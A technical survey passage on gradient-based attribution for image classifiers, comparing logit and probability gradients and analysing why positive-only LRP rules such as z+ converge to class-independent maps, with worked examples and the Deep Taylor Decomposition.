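| Angle between gradients | 36.9° | 5.5° |
| Difference of gradients | $(0,2)$ | $(0,2)$ |

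The network makes the same predictions as the original network, although a reader who looked only at the right-hand column would conclude that it could barely distinguish between its classes.

Lerma and Lucas demonstrated the effect on a real image classifier in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They took a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet and increased every logit by ten times the sum of the activations at the top left position of its last pooling layer. They then applied Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by summing the channels of a late convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient. The heatmaps computed from the logits for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all highlighted the upper left corner, while those computed from the probabilities matched those from the original network. They tested only a few images, but a large sample is unnecessary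 because the cancellation is exact.

### Why logit gradients usually look sensible

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks highlight recognizable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret propose reading $e^{f_k(x)}$, up to a constant factor, as a probability density over images of class $k$. The gradient of logit $k$ then points towards images more typical of that class. Softmax training does not require this density to be accurate, but the gradients would look sensible if it happened to be roughly right.

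To test this, they trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network was trained with score matching, an added term that improves the density, another with a term that makes it worse, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients uphill and measured how many a separately trained classifier recognized.

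| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Worse density | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |

Next they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. The networks with score matching or the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy and the one with the worse density kept the least, as the hypothesis predicts. They also used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the standard network. The gradients of the score-matched and penalized networks were better than the standard network's own gradients for finding its unimportant pixels.

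That last result raises doubts about what the deletion test measures. If another network's gradients can score better than a network's own, a good score may reflect what typical images look like more than how the network being explained makes its decisions. The experiment does not isolate the shared term, though, because the four networks also differ in their predictions. They also use a smooth activation function, so they are not exactly linear around an input.

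Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients. Their appendix adds that loss gradients are not safe either, since a small, high-frequency ripple can change the gradient greatly while hardly changing the loss. That objection applies to the gradient of any output. The shared term is a narrower problem, and choosing a different output removes it.

### Explaining differences between logits

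The gradient of the logit difference $f_k - f_l$ is $g_k - g_l$, so any term shared by $g_k$ and $g_l$ cancels. At $x$, gradient × input for this difference is $(0, 2)$, which sums to the difference itself, $7 - 5 = 2$. All of it is attributed to $x_2$, the only input that affects the choice between the two classes.

To examine all comparisons together, subtract the mean of the rows from every row:

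$$J_c = \left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right) J .$$

Differences between the rows of this centred Jacobian, $J_c$, are the gradients of the logit differences, and adding the same term to every logit leaves $J_c$ unchanged. Its rank is at most $C - 1$ because its rows sum to zero. Any claim that low rank prevents a classifier's gradients from separating its classes should rest on the singular values of $J_c$. With two classes, the singular values cannot support such a claim, because $J_c$ has rank at most one in every two-class network at every input. At $x$ its rows are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, opposite maps that correctly describe the single choice between the two classes.

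Probabilities are another way to remove the shared term. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive

$$\nabla p_k = p_k\Bigl(g_k - \sum_j p_j g_j\Bigr)$$

and point out that a feature with the same derivative for every logit gets a score of zero. The Jacobian of the probabilities has exactly the same rank as $J_c$, because the softmax discards only changes common to all logits. Its singular values can be very different, however, since the softmax is almost flat where the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient of $p_1$ is $p_1p_2(g_1 - g_2)$. At a logit difference of 2 the factor $p_1p_2$ is 0.10, and at a difference of 10 it is 0.00005.

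For a single heatmap that rescales its colours, this factor does not matter until it approaches the limits of numerical precision. It matters when someone compares or averages gradients across inputs. The logarithm of the odds avoids it:

$$\nabla \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = g_k - \sum_{j\ne k}\alpha_j g_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_{m\ne k}e^{f_m}} .$$

This is the gradient of $p_k$ divided by $p_k(1-p_k)$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends log-odds for the related task of tracing a language model's predictions to its training documents. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to the logits has length at least one however confident the model is, while the derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss vanishes as confidence grows. The paper notes that the remaining factor, the Jacobian of the logits, can still make the final gradient small.

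Wang and Wang proposed the same weighting of rival classes for heatmaps in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022). *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts from the target class's logit the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which gives the log-odds. The choice matters when there are many classes, because the mean counts an implausible class as much as the runner-up, whereas the log-odds give more weight to plausible ones.

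In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. They trained a VGG-16 network to recognize 200 bird species and selected images whose second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the top two species differed mainly in intensity. The weighted maps were almost complementary, but this is almost inevitable when two classes share most of the probability, because the maps then show $g_1 - g_2$ and $g_2 - g_1$.

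A masking test gives more independent evidence. Eriksson and colleagues kept only the areas that a map marked as favourable to a species, blurred the rest, and computed each of the top two species' share of their combined probability. Keeping the areas from the second species' ordinary Grad-CAM map raised its share from 0.29 to 0.46, still below the first species' share. Keeping the areas from its weighted map raised its share to 0.76, which reversed the decision.

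### In defence of logit gradients

Someone could deliberately add the shared term to a classifier's logits, but *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) suggests that ordinary training suppresses it. Adding the same number to all the weights that connect one unit of the last hidden layer to the logits shifts every logit equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The loss gradients of these weights therefore sum to zero, so gradient descent on the loss cannot change the sum of the weights. Weight decay then shrinks this sum exponentially towards zero. Kunin and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

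They do not discuss explanations, but their result applies directly. The mean row of $J$ is the mean row of the last weight matrix multiplied by the Jacobian of the rest of the network. When the sums reach zero, the mean row vanishes and $J$ equals $J_c$. Even without weight decay, if the initial weights are independent, the mean row starts at about $1/\sqrt{C}$ of the length of a single row, or a fourteenth for 200 classes. This does not protect against deliberate changes such as the one to VGG19. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, also break the exact conservation.

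The reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues fits this account, since subtracting the mean of the other classes' maps barely changed the bird network's Grad-CAM maps. They attribute this to the small factor that multiplies each subtracted map. But a term common to all 200 classes would survive the averaging at full strength, so any such term must have been small here. The top species' maps are therefore alike because of evidence that these species share with each other but not with the average species. Centring leaves that evidence in place, so removing it requires comparing the top species directly.

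On nine ImageNet networks, they also changed images slightly in the directions given by different gradient maps. Following the plain gradient or the mean contrast raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast or the contrast with the strongest rival raised the probability and the accuracy. The plain gradient is therefore suited to showing what raises a class's score, including evidence shared with similar classes, but not to explaining why one class scored higher than the others.

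Advice on whether to explain logits or probabilities conflicts. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, including for path methods, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input. They allow that logits may suit methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities, while path methods did better with logits. Simple gradients also located the relevant features better with logits. Lerma and Lucas argue from the formulas, so the benchmark is stronger evidence for localization, though locating a feature is a different task from separating two classes.

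### Testing whether maps depend on the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) directly compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on each of 200 images. On an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, gradient-based methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8, while methods that pass back only positive contributions scored almost 1. The paper states that the gradient does not converge to a rank-one matrix. This agrees with its trained networks of up to 50 layers, but as a general statement it conflicts with the limit theorem for very deep random plain networks.

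*There and Back Again* (2020) correlated the maps for the most and least likely classes in a VGG16 network. For plain gradients summed over colour channels, the correlation was negative, which the paper counts as high sensitivity to the class. But a rank-one Jacobian also gives a correlation of $-1$ when the two classes load on its single direction with opposite signs. Detecting low rank therefore requires the absolute value of the correlation, preferably computed for more than two classes. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies a similar score to time series, adds that a poor result may come from the classifier, which may not have learned different features for the two classes.

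A stricter test compares the maps for the two most likely classes. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) took the top 5% of pixels in each map and tested whether the typical overlap was significantly below half. This threshold is lenient, since unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels, but Grad-CAM still failed on three of four ImageNet networks. It passed on DenseNet, but when they computed the maps at that network's final normalization layer instead of its last convolution, four of the five established methods failed.

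Such failures can occur without a low-rank Jacobian. Grad-CAM applies different weights for each class to the same activation maps, so a few strong activations can dominate all its heatmaps even if the gradients differ. Williamson and colleagues' own method removes the component of each class's gradient that lies along the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with that class, and it passed on all four networks. In 4,774 maps, the remainder was always at least a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. This rules out exactly parallel gradients at those layers, but not nearly parallel ones, because gradients 1° apart would leave a remainder of about 2%.

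The maps that separate classes best do not always mark the pixels that most influence the network's confidence. On VGG-19, deleting the top 5% of pixels lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.132 with Williamson and colleagues' method and by 0.154 with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that had failed the overlap test on that network. A map of what separates the two leading classes leaves out the features they share, even though those features can strongly support the prediction against all the other classes.

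## Explanations that send back only positive contributions

In the comparison by Sixt and colleagues, some methods gave nearly the same map for the correct class and a random one. These methods pass back only positive contributions, replacing the factors of the Jacobian with non-negative matrices. The product of these matrices usually comes close to rank one within a few layers, whatever the rank of the Jacobian.

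### Passing relevance from layer to layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the value of one logit and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share. The quantity it distributes is the relevance. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in one layer and $w_{ji}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next, so that $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = w_{ji}a_i$ to the pre-activation of $j$. The simplest version, LRP-0, divides the relevance $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions:

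$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

In a ReLU network without biases, this gives exactly gradient × input. The z+ rule has the same form but replaces every $z_{ij}$, in both the numerator and the denominator, with its positive part $z_{ij}^+ = \max(0, z_{ij})$.

In the example network at $x = (2,1)$, the hidden activations are 3 and 1. The first logit is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 7$, so the hidden units receive relevance 6 and 1. The inputs contribute 2 and 1 to the first hidden unit, which therefore passes back 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. They contribute 2 and $-1$ to the second hidden unit. For this unit, LRP-0 passes back 2 and $-1$, while the z+ rule drops the negative contribution and gives all of the unit's relevance to $x_1$. The z+ map for the first logit is $(4,2) + (1,0) = (5,2)$. For the second logit, the hidden units receive relevance 3 and 2, so the z+ map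 is $(2,1) + (2,0) = (4,1)$.

The gamma rule lies between LRP-0 and the z+ rule. It multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before distributing the relevance, and it approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

| Rule | Map for first logit | Map for second logit | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (gradient × input) | $(6, 1)$ | $(6, -1)$ | 0.95 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | $(5.33, 1.67)$ | $(4.67, 0.33)$ | 0.97 |
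| z+ rule | $(5, 2)$ | $(4, 1)$ | 0.99 |

The z+ maps are already more alike after two layers. They also lose the sign of $x_2$'s effect on the second logit, which falls when $x_2$ rises. Subtracting one z+ map from the other gives $(1,1)$, but the correct attribution of the difference between the classes is $(0,2)$.

### Why the maps converge

A z+ map can be computed for any hidden unit by assigning it a relevance of one and passing that relevance back to the inputs. The resulting scores are non-negative and sum to one. For the two hidden units of the example, the maps are $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(1, 0)$. A unit one layer higher splits its relevance into non-negative shares that also sum to one, so its map is a weighted average of the maps below. For the first logit, the weights are 6/7 and 1/7, which gives $(5/7, 2/7)$. For the second, they are 3/5 and 2/5, which gives $(4/5, 1/5)$. Multiplying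 these averages by the logits, 7 and 5, gives the maps in the table.

Under the z+ rule, each further layer averages the maps of the layer before, which are already averages, without subtracting any. Each new map therefore lies inside the cone spanned by the previous layer's maps. With signed weights, a higher unit could subtract one map from another and produce a map outside that cone.

Sixt and colleagues formalized this as a theorem. If an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ converges to a limit matrix with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns, then the product $A_1A_2\cdots$ approaches a rank-one matrix.

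For the z+ rule the proof is short, because each column of its matrices sums to one. (A column could be zero if a unit had no positive contributions at all, but such a unit is off and receives no relevance.) Take two units $j$ and $k$ in a layer, with shares $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the units $i$ below. Their overlap is

$$\omega_{jk} = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i).$$

This part of the two averages is identical. Only the remaining weight, $1 - \omega_{jk}$, can fall on different maps, so the distance between the maps of $j$ and $k$ is at most $1 - \omega_{jk}$ times the largest distance between any two maps in the layer below. If every pair in every layer overlaps by at least $\omega$, then after $L$ layers the largest distance has shrunk by a factor of at least

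$$(1 - \omega)^{L}.$$

All columns of the product therefore approach the same vector, which is what rank one means for a matrix whose columns sum to one. The condition on orthogonal columns matters because two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is positive in both, and then their overlap is zero. Convergence to a limit matrix keeps the overlaps from shrinking to zero in later layers.

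Without equal column sums, the two column conditions are not sufficient. For example, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

satisfies both, but $A^n/2^n$ approaches a matrix of rank two. The second and third columns grow so much faster than the first that the row they share with it never brings them together. The general theorem therefore needs a further condition, which the z+ rule happens to meet.

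Real networks have a finite number of layers, and those layers differ in size, so a statement about infinite sequences does not apply to them directly. The averaging argument applies directly because it gives a bound after every layer.

A small matrix shows how quickly the maps can merge. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit takes 2/3 of its map from one unit below and 1/3 from the other:

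$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The overlap is 2/3, so each layer cuts the distance between the two maps to a third. After six layers, the largest singular value of $A^6$ is still 1, the second is $(1/3)^6 = 1/729$, and both maps are $(0.50, 0.50)$ to two decimals. If we make the upper right entry of $A$ negative, the matrix becomes a rotation combined with a uniform shrinkage. Both its singular values equal 0.75, and they stay equal to each other at any depth. The entries' sizes have not changed, so the loss of rank comes from their signs alone.

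### The experiments of 2020

Sixt and colleagues tested eight families of methods that modify the backward pass. They ran the tests on a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and on two larger ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

The random-logit test of Sixt and colleagues compares the explanation for the correct class with the explanation for a random one. A second test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down. This destroys the classifier's decision, so an explanation of that decision should change too. Randomizing the last layer sometimes made a logit negative, which flipped the sign of the whole map. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the inverted map and kept the higher similarity. The maps of the positive-only methods hardly changed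 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized.

Both tests compare pictures, and their scores depend on how one scales and compares them. Cosine similarity convergence, a measure that Sixt and colleagues devised, examines the matrix product more directly. It replaces the relevance at some layer $k$ with a random vector, passes this vector back to the input with the method's usual rules, and repeats this with a second, independent random vector. If the layers below $k$ multiply to a rank-one matrix, both vectors come out along the same line, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1 or $-1$. The class and the network's weights stay fixed in this test.

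On the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z+ rule was above $1 - 10^{-6}$, an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. With similarity this high, the layers above can affect only the overall size of the map. Because z+ relevance adds up to the logit, this size is the logit, and scaling the heatmap for display removes it.

The theorem does not cover some of the methods that failed, such as guided backpropagation. This method computes the gradient as usual, except that it sets negative values to zero as they arrive at each ReLU, and it keeps the negative weights. In the example network at $x$, it returns the exact gradients $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, because all the weights into the logits are positive. The evidence that it ignores later layers in real networks comes from experiments and a separate analysis by Nie and colleagues, not from the averaging argument.

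Sixt and colleagues posted a revised version of the paper in February 2024. Its abstract repeats the claims in the 2020 conference version's abstract word for word, including that DeepLIFT is the only exception among the methods tested.

### How the gradient can both converge and not converge

Sixt and colleagues claim that the plain gradient does not converge to rank one. A limit theorem contradicts this for random plain networks, but the claim and the theorem concern very different depths.

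The exponents for random Jacobians put the ratio of the second singular value to the first at roughly $e^{-L/n}$ for a ReLU network of width $n$ and depth $L$. A similar estimate is possible for the z+ rule. Assume Gaussian weights, and treat the weights of each layer as independent of the activations they multiply. The difference between two z+ maps, relative to their size, then shrinks in each layer by a factor of about

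$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(\pi - 1)}{n}} \approx \frac{2.6}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The factor $\pi - 1$ measures how much the positive parts of the weights vary around their mean, and $\pi$ does the same for the activations.

| | True Jacobian | z+ product |
|---|---|---|
| Factor per layer, width 128 | 0.992 | 0.23 |
| Layers until the ratio is a tenth, width 128 | about 300 | 2 |
| Factor per layer, width 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.08 |
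| Layers until the ratio is a tenth, width 1,000 | about 2,300 | 1 |

Width has opposite effects in the two columns. Wider layers make the z+ maps merge faster, because an average over many maps varies less than an average over a few. With signed weights, greater width slows the loss of rank.

The cosine test would show the same contrast. The count $n/(2L+1)$ gives about ten significant directions for a random plain network with six layers of width 128. Two random vectors passed back through its true Jacobian would typically have a cosine of about 0.3 in absolute value, compared with 0.999999 under the z+ rule. At 50 layers and the same width, the second singular value would still be about two thirds of the first. These figures are only a rough guide to the networks in the experiments, because those networks were trained and ResNet-50 has skip connections. But they do show that a test on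 networks of up to 50 layers can't establish whether the gradient converges in the limit.

When the Jacobian has rank one, parallel gradients accurately describe how the logits respond to the input. But a z+ product can become rank one after five layers even when the logits respond to quite different features, so it can mislead a user.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative quantities, yet its maps continue to depend on the later layers. It compares each unit's activation with the activation at a reference input, such as a black image, and passes back finite differences instead of derivatives. Let $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and the negative weights of a layer, and let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the coefficients that the layer above assigns to positive and negative changes. For a unit whose activation lies above its reference value, DeepLIFT passes back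 the corresponding entry of

$$(W^+)^\top r^+ + (W^-)^\top r^- .$$

The second term lets negative weights carry information from one stream into the other, whereas the z+ rule would delete that information. When $r^+ = r^-$, the sum is $W^\top r$, which keeps the signs of all the weights. The two are equal under the simpler of DeepLIFT's two rules for ReLUs. In a network without biases and with zero as the reference, that rule reproduces gradient × input, so for the example network it gives $(6,1)$ and $(6,-1)$.

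To confirm that the mixing was responsible, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In the altered DeepLIFT, positive coefficients were multiplied only by positive weights and negative coefficients only by negative weights, and the method converged like the others. The negative stream also converges because the product of two matrices with no positive entries has no negative entries.

Like the simpler DeepLIFT rule, LRP-0 avoids this problem because it keeps the signed weights. Both methods produce maps that are less smooth than positive-only maps. The gradients of deep networks tend to be noisy, and this noise was one of the original reasons for modifying the backward pass.

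### Why mixed rules help only in part

Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2020 that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that the resulting maps change with the class, but add that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. The overlap argument shows why both statements hold.

A convolutional unit receives input only from a small patch of the layer below. Units at opposite corners of the image may share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal and their maps never merge, but units in different channels at the same position receive input from the same patch, and their maps merge quickly. After several convolutional layers, each position in the last feature map therefore has roughly one fixed z+ map, whichever of its channels the relevance enters through.

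LRP-0 in the fully connected layers determines the amount and sign of the relevance each position receives. The final heatmap is the sum of the fixed maps, each weighted by the relevance at its position. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a final feature map with 8 × 8 positions, where the choice of class affects only 64 weights, one for each grid cell. The fine detail inside each cell stays almost the same when the class changes, even though it looks informative.

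A heatmap of this kind can show that "dog" depends on the left half of a picture and "cat" on the right. If both classes depend on the same animal's head, one on the ears and the other on the muzzle, the map may not distinguish them. Separating classes by location also relies on the limited mixing between distant positions in convolutional networks. In a fully connected network, the z+ layers would merge all the maps into one.

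### The dispute over CLEVR

The best case for the z+ rule comes from tests in which the right answer is known. Arras and colleagues (2022) used CLEVR, a collection of scenes with questions about the objects in them. The scenes are computer-generated, so the exact pixels of the object that a question refers to are available. They found that z+ maps, which they call LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, highlighted these objects particularly well. They suggested that the convergence Sixt and colleagues described might matter only in very deep networks.

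The rates do not support that suggestion, since a six-layer network already showed near-perfect convergence. But the good localization still needed explaining, so Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up. They trained the same kind of network, a relation network, to 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues had reported. For 1,000 cases they then computed a z+ map for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same category (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and for the correct answer to a different question about the scene.

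The map for the wrong answer looked the same as the map for the right one, but changing the question moved the highlighted area. Average differences were small in both comparisons, although changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with near-maximum differences.

Sixt and Landgraf trace this to the network's architecture. A relation network forms all 4,096 pairs of positions in its 8 × 8 feature map and attaches a numerical encoding of the question to each pair. Positions that match the question produce stronger activations in the next layers. The z+ rule distributes relevance in proportion to activations times positive weights, so the matching positions receive more of it, whichever answer the user chooses to explain. The maps locate the object because the question enters the network before the layers that compute the answer.

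On this account, Arras and colleagues were right that the maps locate the object, but this doesn't show that the maps explain the network's answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the final layers so that the network answered "sphere" for every cube, the map would not reveal the change.

However, their experiment also has a weakness, because a wrong answer from the same category concerns the same object. A network choosing between "cube" and "sphere" should use the same pixels for both, so even a perfect explanation would highlight the same area and differ only in its signs and finer detail. The unchanged location is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. They also did not report randomizing the deeper layers of this network. Explaining another answer changes which last-layer weights the method uses, so it tests only that layer. For the layers below, their conclusion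 relies on the earlier theorem and experiments.

### Criticism of randomization tests

Another defence of the z+ rule is that the tests it fails may be unreliable. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, observed that these randomization tests rank explanation methods differently from measures of faithfulness, which check how the model's output responds to changes in the features that a map marks as important. The paper gives two reasons to distrust the randomization tests.

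First, an uninformative map can easily score well. A map of freshly generated noise changes completely when someone randomizes the network, which counts as a success. Noisy gradient maps may benefit from the same effect, so their better scores don't prove that they describe the decision more accurately.

The second is that randomizing the upper layers does not change the activations below them. A channel with very large activations will probably contribute strongly to the output whatever random weights follow it. An accurate explanation of the randomized network would then still highlight many of the same features, so we can expect it to change only partly.

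Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization tests are inadequate for ranking methods. This seems right, and it weakens the second test in the 2020 experiments. It does not affect the random-logit test or cosine similarity convergence, which do not change the network's weights, or the averaging argument. If the matrices have no negative entries and enough overlap, the maps merge, whether or not a particular test detects it.

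### What the common map shows

Convergence to one map does not determine what that map looks like. Maps from the z+ rule tend to outline the objects in a picture, whereas users would have noticed an arbitrary pattern. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that both guided backpropagation and the z+ rule filter out negative terms during the backward pass and thereby produce a map aligned with the input image, meaning that the cosine between map and image is high.

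Their theorem applies to a random network with one hidden layer, whose weights have mean zero and no preferred direction. If the layer is wide enough, the map is approximately the input itself, up to scale. A ReLU unit is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. Adding many such vectors with positive coefficients cancels their random parts and leaves the direction of the input. The z+ rule gives the same result for a slightly different reason. In a wide random layer, the positive weights leaving each input feature have nearly the same average, so only the activation that multiplies those weights distinguishes one feature from another.

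The result complements the rank-one theorem. The averaging argument shows that the maps for different classes coincide, and alignment suggests that this shared map is close to the picture. This would make the maps easy to recognize and hard to change by randomizing weights. Zheng and colleagues interpret them as the input information that the network uses in its decision. That interpretation goes further than the theorem, because an untrained network, which makes no meaningful decision, also produces such a map.

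### Which rules people use

"LRP" can refer to different calculations. The original advice for deep networks, from 2017, was to apply the z+ rule in every layer except the first. By 2019 Montavon and colleagues recommended a combination of LRP-0, the gamma rule and LRP-ε, which adds a small number to the denominator of LRP-0 to keep the division stable. Sixt and Landgraf criticize this advice as vague because it largely leaves users to choose the rule for each layer by judging which explanation is easiest to understand.

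Researchers still study the positive-only version. Zheng and colleagues chose it in 2025 to represent LRP because of the quality of its images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey of attribution methods, lists failed sanity checks as a common consequence of modifying the backward rules, with guided backpropagation as its example, and treats the choice of rule as something papers should report. For LRP, this means stating the rule for each layer and the value of $\gamma$ where it applies. Otherwise, of two heatmaps with the same label, one may come from gradient × input, which keeps every sign in the network, and the other from the z+ rule, which can lose information about the chosen class within six layers.

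## Root points in the Deep Taylor Decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derived the z+ rule and several related rules from Taylor expansions of a network's layers around chosen root points. Later papers cited this derivation as a reason to trust layer-wise relevance propagation. Sixt and Landgraf re-examined the theory to find out why it permits a rule that loses information about the later layers, and concluded that it permits almost any rule.

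### One expansion from one root

A first-order Taylor explanation compares the input $x$ with a root point $\tilde x$ and gives feature $i$ the score

$$R_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

The scores add up to the difference $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$ if the gradient stays the same along some path from the root to the input. In a ReLU network, this holds when both points lie in the same linear region.

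The first logit of the example network is 7 at $x = (2,1)$. At the root $(1,0)$ both hidden units are on, as they are at $x$, and the logit is 3. The gradient is $(3,1)$ and the inputs differ by $(1,1)$, so the scores are $(3,1)$. They sum to 4, which is the difference between the two logits.

At the root $(0,1)$ the second hidden unit is off and the logit is 2. The gradient there is $(2,2)$ and the inputs differ by $(2,0)$, so the scores are $(4,0)$. They again sum to 4, but the true difference is 5. Using the gradient at $x$ instead gives $(6,0)$, which sums to more than 5. The straight path from the root to $x$ enters the region of $x$ at $(1,1)$, so the logit rises at a rate of 2 for the first half and 3 for the second, and no single gradient describes both halves. The error is small here, but Sixt and Landgraf note that it has no general bound, since the gradient in another region can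 be completely different.

The Deep Taylor Decomposition also requires the output to be zero at the root, so that the scores account for the whole output rather than a difference between two outputs. The point $(1,0)$ does not meet this condition. No point in the region around $x$ does, because the first logit equals $3x_1 + x_2$ there and is always positive. The logit is zero only where both hidden units are off, and the gradient is also zero there, so a root such as $(-1,0)$ would give both features a score of zero. The only zero that touches the region around $x$ is the origin, at the region's tip.

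### Zero as a root, with and without biases

In a ReLU network without biases, the origin always works as a root point in the limit. Montavon and colleagues take the root $\varepsilon x$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. Shrinking the input this way doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so the root stays in the same linear region as $x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the scores at $x = (2,1)$ are $(5.94, 0.99)$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, they approach $(6,1)$, which is gradient × input.

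Biases can spoil this in two ways, and a single unit with one input is enough to see both.

| At $x = 3$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Output at the origin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Origin touches the region of $x$ | yes | no | yes |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a positive bias, the origin lies in the same linear region as the input, but the function is not zero there, so gradient × input explains the difference of 3 and leaves 1 unexplained. With a negative bias, the function is zero at the origin, but the origin lies outside the input's linear region. The suitable root is 1, where the unit switches on, and it gives the correct score of 2.

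The original theory recommended biases of zero or below, so that the origin would be a root. Sixt and Landgraf object with the case in the middle column, where every bias is $-1$. The network's units are then off at the origin, so its output and gradient there are both zero. Their further claim that any input with a positive output has a non-zero gradient is not quite true of deeper networks. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2))$ equals 1 for every $x$ above 2, so its gradient there is zero. Their conclusion still holds, because a function can't rise from 0 to a positive value within a region where its gradient is zero.

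### Why expand layer by layer

Montavon and his co-authors gave several reasons not to apply Taylor's theorem to the whole network at once. The nearest root may be an image that looks the same as the input, as with adversarial examples, so the difference between the two would be uninformative. Finding a root is also a hard optimization problem, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Sixt and Landgraf suspect a more general cause is that the linear regions are tiny. In the worst case, the number of these regions grows exponentially with depth.

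The Deep Taylor Decomposition tries to avoid these problems by dividing the work. It starts with the logit as the relevance of the output and expands it as a function of the last hidden layer, which gives each hidden unit a relevance. That relevance is itself a function of the layer below, so the method expands it in turn, around a root chosen for that unit, and adds up the results. If $f_l$ maps the activations $a$ of layer $l$ to the next layer, then

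$$R^{l}(a) = \sum_j \left.\frac{\partial R^{l+1}_j(f_l(a))}{\partial a}\right|_{a = r^{(j)}} \odot\, (a - r^{(j)}),$$

where $r^{(j)}$ is the root for unit $j$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

In the example network, the first logit is $2h_1 + h_2$, and the hidden activations at $x$ are $(3,1)$. Expanding from the root $(0,0)$ in the hidden layer gives the units relevance 6 and 1. As functions of the input, these relevances are $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Any point on the line $x_1 = -x_2$ is a zero of the first, and any point on $x_1 = x_2$ is a zero of the second. To pick one, the method walks from $x$ along a search direction $v$ until it meets the line:

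$$r^{(j)} = x - \frac{w_j \cdot x + b_j}{w_j \cdot v}\, v .$$

Each propagation rule corresponds to a direction in which to search for a root point. The w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, corresponds to searching along the weight vector, which leads to the nearest root.

| Rule | Search direction | Root for first unit | Root for second unit | Map for first logit |
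|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | the input | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(6,1)$ |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | the input, doubled where the weight is positive | $(0,0)$ | $(0.67, 0.67)$ | $(5.33, 1.67)$ |
| z+ rule | the input, only where the weight is positive | $(0,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(5,2)$ |
| w² rule | the weights | $(0.5,-0.5)$ | $(1.5,1.5)$ | $(3.5,3.5)$ |

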